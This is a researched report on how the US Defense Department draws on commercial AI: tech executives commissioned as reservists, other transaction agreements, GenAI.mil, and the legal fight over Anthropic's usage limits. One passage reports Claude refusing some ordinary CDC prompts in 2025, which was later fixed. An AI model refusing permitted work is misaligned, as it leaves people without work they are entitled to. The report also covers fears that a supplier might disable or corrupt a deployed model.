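On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve and assigned them to a new unit, Detachment 201. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) lists them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research leader who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Three more joined in June 2026: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, a cofounder of Facebook's AI research group.

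The officers keep their civilian jobs. Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* reported at the outset that each would serve about 120 hours a year, often remotely, and would skip basic training. At that rate, the first four would give the Army about 480 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of a full-time job. A month after the ceremony, they were still in training and had no assignments, according to Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025).

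The conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict on paper. According to an Army spokesperson cited in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), members must step aside from any matter that affects their financial interests and may not take part in choosing vendors. They file a confidential financial disclosure and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task before members start it. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, gave the example of Sankar, who could not work on any AI program as a reservist but had been very helpful on managing talent.

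This restriction protects the Army from an obvious abuse, but it keeps the chief technology officer of a leading military AI company away from the subject he knows best.

The unit's accomplishments are unclear. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first group with influencing work on munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories and depots, autonomous systems and defenses against drones. It gives no details, and when DefenseScoop asked for some, a spokesperson repeated the list. Miller was more specific, saying the officers had helped to place software developers in operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, find ways to make critical munitions faster, and apply lessons from self-driving cars to aerial and maritime robots. These accounts all come from the Army, which has an interest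 in the unit's success, and they do not separate what the executives contributed from what the staff would have done anyway.

Miller said the executives need to be in uniform because units respond differently to someone in uniform, and because the executives can then be deployed like other soldiers. A civilian adviser with the same 120 hours would probably have had a harder time getting a brigade's attention. The rank also gives an executive standing inside the Army that his company's competitors lack, and he keeps that standing even when he is recused from contract decisions.

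### Clearances, citizenship and pay

Most of these routes eventually require a security clearance. Investigators check an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and in early 2025 a top secret clearance took roughly eight months on average. In that time, a newer AI model may replace the one an engineer knows best. The Army says it has shortened its process for direct commissions from more than 18 months to about six.

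Faster security clearances would not help most technologists who are not US citizens. A 1995 presidential order restricts clearances to citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners who have rare skills, and a large share of the researchers at American AI companies were born abroad. Foreigners can still take part in unclassified consultations. When the Defense Innovation Board drafted its AI principles, it heard from scholars at universities in Australia and Britain, and attendees did not need clearances.

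Low pay deters technologists from full-time government work more than from advising. An executive who gives three weeks a year to the Army loses little income, while a senior researcher who joins the civil service may give up most of theirs. The department can therefore attract well-paid technologists most easily through part-time arrangements, which let them keep their jobs and shares but create conflicts of interest.

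Secrecy also limits how useful the advice is. Someone without a clearance can recommend that every AI system have a defined use and a way to shut it off, but cannot find out whether a given targeting system has either. A cleared adviser may be able to find out, but usually cannot tell the public. JASON has sometimes done both, because agencies have chosen to release some of its reports.

### Advisers with money at stake

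Critics of these arrangements often point to Eric Schmidt. While he chaired the AI commission, he pressed for more defense spending on faster adoption of military AI and invested in AI startups through his venture firm, Innovation Endeavors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that he also promoted other transaction agreements, which let the department buy outside the standard contracting rules. He praised them to Congress in 2018 and recommended them in 2019 as chair of the Defense Innovation Board. His advice on spending and contracting is closer to the self-interest critics fear than the AI principles are, since the principles would have put testing and audit duties on the kind of product he was investing in.

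Andreessen's position on the Defense Policy Board raises the same concern. His firm backs Anduril, Shield AI, Skydio and Saronic, all of which have contracts with the department, according to Truthout's *Half the Members of Trump’s New Pentagon Policy Board*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*, pointed out that the appointment is legal but his financial disclosure is not public. Truthout found that at least eight of the board's 15 members have close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments. In 2003, the Center for Public Integrity found that nine of its 30 members had ties to major defense contractors. The two counts use different definitions, so they do not prove that the problem has grown, but it is older than Silicon Valley's interest in the board.

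The companies also try to influence Congress directly. Defense lobbying spending by the nine AI firms in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' tally of defense funding rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over the past decade. Campaign contributions from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control defense policy rose about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. These sums are small compared with what the five largest defense contractors spend, and part of the growth is to be expected from firms that had little defense business ten years ago.

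People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with defense contracts. Christian Brose ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee before taking a senior post at Anduril.

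Defenders of these appointments argue that useful advisers nearly always have ties to industry. Someone who knows how the newest models fail has probably built them recently, and so likely holds shares in a company that sells them. Banning such people would leave the department with professors and with engineers who left the industry years ago, and JASON's 2017 report on AI is a warning against relying on outsiders alone. The defenders add that advisers can recuse themselves from decisions in which they stand to gain.

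Recusal works best for decisions about a particular contract. It is much less useful when an adviser urges the Army to buy more autonomous systems of every kind, since that advice helps a whole industry without naming a company. Outsiders also cannot check whether anyone has recused himself, because the disclosure forms are confidential and the Army does not publish the officers' tasks. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*, reported that ethics watchdogs were asking for answers about Detachment 201.

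The Defense Innovation Board's work on the AI principles suggests a better arrangement, at least for subjects the department can discuss openly. The board's chair had a conflict of interest, but the board heard from committed opponents of military AI, published most of the participants' names and posted transcripts of its public hearings, so anyone could compare its advice with the evidence behind it.

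## How the Pentagon buys AI from commercial companies

For decades, standard contracting rules discouraged commercial software companies from selling the Defense Department products it wanted. Within about a year of opening, DIU had used powers Congress had already granted to create a faster purchasing method, and the CDAO now buys from the leading AI companies in much the same way. These purchases are harder for outsiders, including members of Congress, to follow than ordinary contracts.

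### Why software companies stayed away

Standard contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets many of the terms in advance. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) lists what bothers companies that seldom sell to the government: the time it takes to award a contract, the intellectual property terms, and the need for a special accounting system. The accounting system is a significant expense because a software company that charges a market price may never have recorded its costs in the form federal auditors expect, and would have to start doing so for one customer.

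The intellectual property terms worry companies whose main asset is their code. These terms give the government rights to use a supplier's software, technical data and documentation, which can affect the company's valuation, according to Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data*. The General Services Administration has proposed a stricter rule for AI companies that could give the government broad ownership of the modifications and configurations a company makes for it, with no corresponding rights for the company.

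Officials also had to write detailed specifications before the department could buy or build anything, under a process called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which Hegseth has since abolished. That process suits aircraft carriers better than software that its makers change every few weeks. The department is the only American buyer of aircraft carriers and had grown used to setting the terms. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist at DIU in its early years, said in a 2021 podcast that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley.

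A company that put up with all this could still run out of money. A research office might pay a startup for a prototype and like the result, but the military needed a separate contract to buy it in quantity, usually after another competition. People in the industry call this gap the valley of death because many startups cannot keep paying their engineers until the larger contract arrives.

### From problem statement to production

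DIU's solution was the other transaction agreement, which falls outside the standard contracting rules. NASA first used such agreements in the 1950s. Congress gave DARPA the power to use them in 1989 and later extended it to the whole Defense Department. Section 4021 of title 10 of the US Code now covers agreements for research, and section 4022 covers those for prototypes, which can include a commercial product put to a new military use. The Competition in Contracting Act and the Contract Disputes Act do not apply to either type.

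These agreements used to stop, for the most part, at the prototype, so they could not get a startup across the valley of death. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016 changed that. An amendment of fewer than 150 words, now part of section 4022, allowed the department to take a successful prototype directly into production. Dailey noticed it while reading the act, which ran to more than 500 pages, and DIU built its procedure around it:

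1. A military office describes a problem it wants solved, without specifying the product.
2. DIU publishes the problem in a commercial solutions opening, a call for proposals that needs no formal bids.
3. Companies pitch with a short paper, slides or a video demonstration. Officials judge each pitch on its merits and may choose several.
4. DIU and each chosen company negotiate a prototype other transaction agreement from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". Everything is open to negotiation, including who owns the data and the intellectual property.
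5. If the prototype succeeds, the department may order it in quantity from the same company, under another such agreement or a standard contract, without a new competition.

The department can skip the second competition because it counts the commercial solutions opening as the first. Rejected companies also have less chance to delay the process. They can protest the award of a standard contract, but it is unclear how far they can challenge an other transaction agreement in court.

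GAO describes an award elsewhere in the department that went from prototype to production. The National Background Investigation Services system is software for the background checks behind security clearances. The department signed a prototype agreement for it in 2018, and the agency in charge planned to deploy it fully in 2019. The work ran late, and GAO found that the agency had no reliable schedule or cost estimate. The agency still signed a production agreement in 2021 and had committed $324 million by April 2025.

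The CDAO's Tradewinds program has shortened the pitch further, to an uploaded company video of no more than five minutes. Evaluators meet at least once a month to decide which products to admit to an online marketplace for government users only, where any office may buy them without running its own competition. Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar con videos* (2026), which draws on an investigation by Wired, reported that some awards had taken less than a week and that the program had led to more than $3.26 billion in awards by February 2026. By law, the department can put up to $500 million into a single agreement without notifying Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take part in Tradewinds, though none has confirmed that its current agreements came through it.

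### Growth and missing records

The Defense Department made about 1,700 awards under other transaction agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, according to the Bulletin. By GAO's count, the money rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 Hegseth made these agreements the default for software, and in April the president ordered the department to prefer them generally. GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026), a market analysis for contractors, found spending steady over those years, so the orders had no dramatic effect at first. The orders may also go further than the law allows. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) notes that officials want to use the agreements for every type of project, but the statutes tie them to research and prototypes. It suggests that Congress could widen the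 authority.

The main direct recipients are consortium managers and established contractors, not startups. Ten organizations received 57 percent of the $62.9 billion the department committed from 2021 to 2024. Four of them manage consortia, which are groups of companies and universities among which the department distributes projects, and four are established contractors (Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon). Most consortium members are newcomers to defense, so some of the money reaches smaller firms. About 94 percent of the total went to agreements in which at least one "nontraditional" contractor had a significant role, but the department does not know how much those contractors received. The label is also broad, since GAO's list of nontraditional contractors includes Microsoft.

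In 2021 and 2022 the department's inspector general found that officials did not know how many of these agreements existed, what they were worth, or which prototypes had gone into production. GAO found similar problems in 2025. The department had reported to Congress 48 standard production contracts that grew out of prototype agreements, but only seven were standard production contracts. Most of the others were other transaction agreements. Officials said the error occurred because they had left a data field out of their request to contracting staff, and they have since restored it. The 2016 amendment was meant to get prototypes into soldiers' hands, and without an accurate count nobody can tell how often that happens.

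The department sends Congress a yearly list of transactions but does not publish it. USAspending, the website where people usually look up federal contracts, omits these agreements. Another federal database includes them, but in February 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to a site that requires an account, according to Poulson in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

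### Ceilings and payments

The CDAO's four 2025 agreements with frontier AI companies are all prototype other transaction agreements. OpenAI received its award in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received theirs on 14 July. The department may spend up to $200 million under each agreement. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) reported that the total would reach $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option.

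The department's obligation, the sum it has legally committed to pay, was one percent of the ceiling for each of the three July awards. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists it as $1,999,998 per award. OpenAI's award began with the same obligation. By the end of March 2026, the department had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement database entry for the award.

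| Agreement | Ceiling | Committed | Date of committed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CDAO prototype | $200 million | $2.0 million | March 2026 |
| Anthropic, CDAO prototype | $200 million | $2.0 million | July 2025 |
| Google, CDAO prototype | $200 million | $2.0 million | July 2025 |
| xAI, CDAO prototype | $200 million | $2.0 million | July 2025 |
| OpenAI, training for Cyber Command | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | October 2025 |
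| Microsoft, augmented-reality headsets for the Army | $21.9 billion | $1.4 billion | April 2025 |

OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, committed 75 percent more money than the widely reported CDAO award. It received little attention until Poulson wrote about it the following spring. Microsoft's headset had technical problems, and the Army cut back the program. In 2025 the Army was planning a new competition for a different version.

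These records probably understate what the AI companies earn from the department. Military users also reach commercial models through products such as Palantir's Maven, in which case the payments go to Palantir first. A contract document dated 27 February 2026 and obtained by The Intercept covers OpenAI's work on classified networks, yet a month after that date the public record showed no new money. The available documents do not show whether OpenAI was working for very little or the department was paying it some other way.

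OpenAI reported annualized revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, so even the full $200 million ceiling, spread over two years, would have added only about one percent a year. The prototype agreement is worth more as a way to win production work. HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as competed, and a competed prototype that succeeds can lead to a production order without further competition.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

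GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI portal, is intended for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. When it launched in December 2025, Google's Gemini was its only frontier model. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon, but ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Claude was never added because of Anthropic's dispute with the department. All three available models are approved for sensitive but unclassified data, and people use them largely for paperwork such as plans, logistics documents and travel forms.

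The department measures the site's success mainly by how many people use it, and there is less evidence about results. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the department's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an AI agent his team built in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. That figure comes from the people who made the tool and covers only one task. The saving also seems to have depended on programmers sitting next to the users, which a website cannot provide to two million people a week.

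On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks, both for secret data and for its most highly classified systems. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but they sell different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX build frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly supply computing infrastructure in this arrangement, Nvidia is best known for its chips, and Reflection is a startup that Nvidia backs.

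The announcement gave no prices or dates. A department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies already had contracts, while others with announced agreements were still finalizing the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the department now had diverse suppliers. The remark was aimed at Anthropic, whose Claude was already running on classified networks inside Maven. Michael's principle is sound, but the department had not followed it on GenAI.mil, where Google had no frontier competitor for almost nine months.

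### Speed and accountability

Palantir's Shyam Sankar told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the department should become more comfortable with other transaction agreements. Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, two of DIU's first leaders, make a related case in their book *Unit X*. They write that the engineers who heard Ash Carter at Stanford cared about money, even if they may not have cared about defending the liberal order, and that DIU had to offer them money on familiar terms. A startup may go out of business while waiting two years for a contract. Hegseth accepted the risk of buying faster in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the department would rather waste some money than send troops to war with old equipment.

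The agreements shorten the time to a signature. Space Force officials told GAO that one of them had cut two to three months from a selection process that they expected to last five. Officials at the Space Development Agency, which buys satellites, said some companies would not be working with the agency without them. But projects can still move slowly after signing. The background-check system ran late, and ChatGPT took more than a year to get from OpenAI's award to GenAI.mil. Defense officials told GAO that a well-written agreement cannot make up for a badly planned purchase.

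Frank Kendall, who ran the department's purchasing under President Obama, encouraged the use of other transaction agreements in some cases, but he told the Bulletin that they are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals and that a badly written one makes it very hard to hold a contractor to its promises. Officials in charge of large weapons programs seem to share part of his concern. Of 18 programs GAO examined, 10 had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to see the contractor's costs and avoid overpaying. AI projects are less likely to make that switch. Space Force officials thought a small, software-heavy project was a better fit for going directly from prototype to production, and a frontier model is more like such a project than like a missile.

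Palantir's history complicates its case. In 2016 it had to sue the Army under the 1994 law that favors commercial products before it could win an Army contract. A small company that loses out to Palantir today under the kind of agreement Sankar recommends may be unable to bring a similar lawsuit.

Testing is another worry. Heidy Khlaaf, in remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the CDAO took to make its four awards. The department could still test the models after signing and before deploying them, but the public would have trouble finding out whether it had. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, told DefenseScoop that when he ran the department's first AI center he always discussed testing with reporters, leaving out anything sensitive, because he felt he owed it to people.

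Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 6 July, mainly about secrecy. She wrote that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the May agreements except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, any differences between them, and an explanation of how officials compare the accuracy of rival models. She requested answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible.

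Warren also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. Reflection has funding from 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner. Warren asked whether any defense official had been in touch with him about the award, but offered no evidence that anyone had. There may be a good reason for the choice, since Michael said he wanted suppliers of open models as well as closed ones. However, the department has not published the criteria it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the award was a sensible bet on a young company or a sweetheart deal of the kind Kendall described.

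Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a contract for classified work can reveal what the military is trying to do. But most of it does little to speed up buying. DIU's method is fast because officials skip detailed specifications, special accounting and a second competition. They would lose almost no time if, after signing a contract, they published what they paid, how they chose the supplier and when they changed the terms.

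The department can also use contracts to make demands of AI companies. In October 2026 it issued standard contract language to enforce the president's order against "woke" AI, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A company has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an output that appears to break the rules, and officials may ask how it trained and evaluated the model. Officials could use similar clauses to ask how often a model makes mistakes in military work.

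## Who decides what the military may do with a company's model

Contracts also let AI companies make demands of the department. Nearly every AI company has a usage policy, which lists things customers agree not to do with its models. A government office that buys on the company's normal terms accepts this policy too. An "all lawful purposes" clause removes these restrictions, so the department may use the model for anything the law allows, including uses the company considers dangerous or wrong.

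The choice of contract term doesn't affect most military work, because no company objects to summarizing reports or scheduling repairs. The conflict is over legal or arguably legal uses that a company forbids. The effect of a usage policy therefore depends on how much the law already prohibits.

A company can also change its policy at any time. Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted those words, though it kept a ban on using its service to develop weapons or injure people. The company said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA. By the end of the year, it had agreed to work with Anduril on defenses against drones.

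### What the law already forbids

No statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. An officer who has a good understanding of what a weapon will attack in an area may have exercised enough judgment by sending it there.

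Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. Developers must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, and department lawyers must review it. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden missile attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

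A defense secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, which requires only that the secretary report changes within 30 days. Hegseth may not need to rewrite it, since the Barrier Removal Board he created in January can waive requirements not set by statute. The law of war still binds the department, but it restricts whom an attack may harm and does not specify whether a person or a machine must pick the target.

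Several laws govern surveillance of Americans. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order before the government wiretaps someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, and Executive Order 12333 restricts what the intelligence agencies may collect about Americans. The Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of troops in civilian law enforcement.

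Most of these rules govern how the government collects information itself, and they restrict buying it far less. Data brokers sell records of people's phone locations and online browsing. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought, and the NSA later confirmed to him that it bought records of internet traffic within the United States.

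For a long time, agencies could probably do only so much with such records because people had to sort through them. A language model can read and link millions of them with little human labor, so an agency could combine a series of legal purchases into a profile of nearly anyone, and no law clearly prohibits that.

### How the talks broke down

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later reconstructed the dispute from emails and sworn statements. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for these customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and, according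 to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while those bans were in force.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email.

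Amodei defended the two limits by arguing that Claude could not yet be trusted to choose whom to kill, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email of 15 January he told Michael that Anthropic had based its proposals on knowledge of how these particular models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's conduct of operations. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

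By then both sides were also arguing in public. In a memo of 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, and that month Amodei published an essay calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would issue a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and this would shut Anthropic out of defense work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply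 what national defense needs. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off Anthropic the same day. The NNSA, which had been working with Anthropic on nuclear safeguards, issued stop-work orders to the company.

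Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to an agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* (2026) quotes more of the message, in which Michael had one remaining demand. He wanted the clause on bulk data collection to say "in accordance with" where Anthropic had written "only as permitted under". The change could matter a good deal. Under Anthropic's wording, the department arguably has to point to a law that permits the collection, while under Michael's it may be enough that no law forbids it. The laws neither permit nor forbid purchases of commercial data.

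### How broad Anthropic's limits were

Michael described Anthropic as wanting far more than two exceptions. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, he wrote that the company had asserted an approval role in the "operational decision chain", used the negotiations for its own publicity, and questioned the use of its technology during active military operations.

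Michael later explained the approval role in a sworn declaration. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He has also written that 15 witnesses heard Amodei say he would consider an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy. An offer to make exceptions loosens a ban, so counting it as a demand for more power is odd. Still, an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, so Michael's complaint has some force as an objection to the ban.

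The complaint about active operations concerned a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. RedState reports that the company placed in the court record press accounts that identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the use of Claude in the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

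Government lawyers also pointed out that Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

The two sides may disagree partly because they are describing different stages of the talks. Anthropic's policy contained more restrictions when the talks started, and an official who remembers that version can fairly call it broad. By the end, only two restrictions remained. Those two were still somewhat vague, since somebody has to decide how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass" and how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being fully autonomous. Under a usage policy, the company would at least have had an opinion on those questions, and the department did not want to argue with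 it.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth sent Anthropic two designation letters under different statutes, which must be challenged in different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Defense Department national security systems | Federal purchasing generally |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
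| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Latest ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin heard the challenges to the § 3252 designation and to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction against all three, but left the department free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, the judges expressly avoided the merits and decided only that the balance of harms favored the government. MeriTalk quotes them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the department obtains AI during a war. Defense contractors therefore still could not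 use Claude in their work for the department.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which she thought applied to covert sabotage and hacking. Congress passed the law because it feared malicious code and counterfeit parts in military networks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. Government lawyers dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not access the deployed model, and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do the same.

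She also found serious procedural failures. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's notices contained no such discussion. Department rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority for his order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

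Finally, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo supported this claim by listing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin also cited the government's continuing cooperation with a company it had treated as a potential saboteur. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the NSA reportedly began using the model. Anthropic signed the administration's AI accord.

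The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the main question was whether "otherwise manipulate" in § 4713 requires a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that it does not. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates its product when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, because it is deliberately shaping how the product works. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, because that statute refers to an "adversary", which implies hostility, while § 4713 refers to "any person".

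Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At oral argument in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even if the restriction is lawful.

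Her warning about the ruling's reach seems right. The National Law Review gives the example of an online software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill, which could count as a risk of denying the government access. Every frontier AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority would presumably answer that the Defense Department had a more specific fear, that Anthropic might block functions the department considered "contractually authorized and necessary". But then the test would depend largely on how the department itself reads a contract.

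The two courts also disagree about motive, which the wording of the statutes cannot explain. The D.C. Circuit found that a contract dispute had caused the exclusion, since the department had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and kept negotiating after Amodei's essays appeared. That is good evidence that officials did not set out to punish the company for its general views on AI safety. It does less to explain why Michael's memo complained about the press. Anthropic's refusal of the terms probably started the conflict, and the publicity probably made the response harsher. The judges differed over whether the department would have treated a supplier that refused quietly the same way.

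The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the less drastic measure of slowly reviewing each system that used Claude. It doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic much, noting that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A company growing that quickly could lose billions in business without being badly hurt.

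On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings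 in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not yet announced a decision.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company will not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company claims stronger protections than Anthropic's earlier contract provided, and it published some of the wording of its own contract. After criticism of the surveillance clause, OpenAI announced an addition to the agreement on 2 March.

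| Subject | February text | March addition | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General scope | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols | None announced | Who decides whether a use is lawful |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | None announced | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
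| Other high-stakes decisions | The model will not take decisions that need human approval under the same rules | None announced | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |
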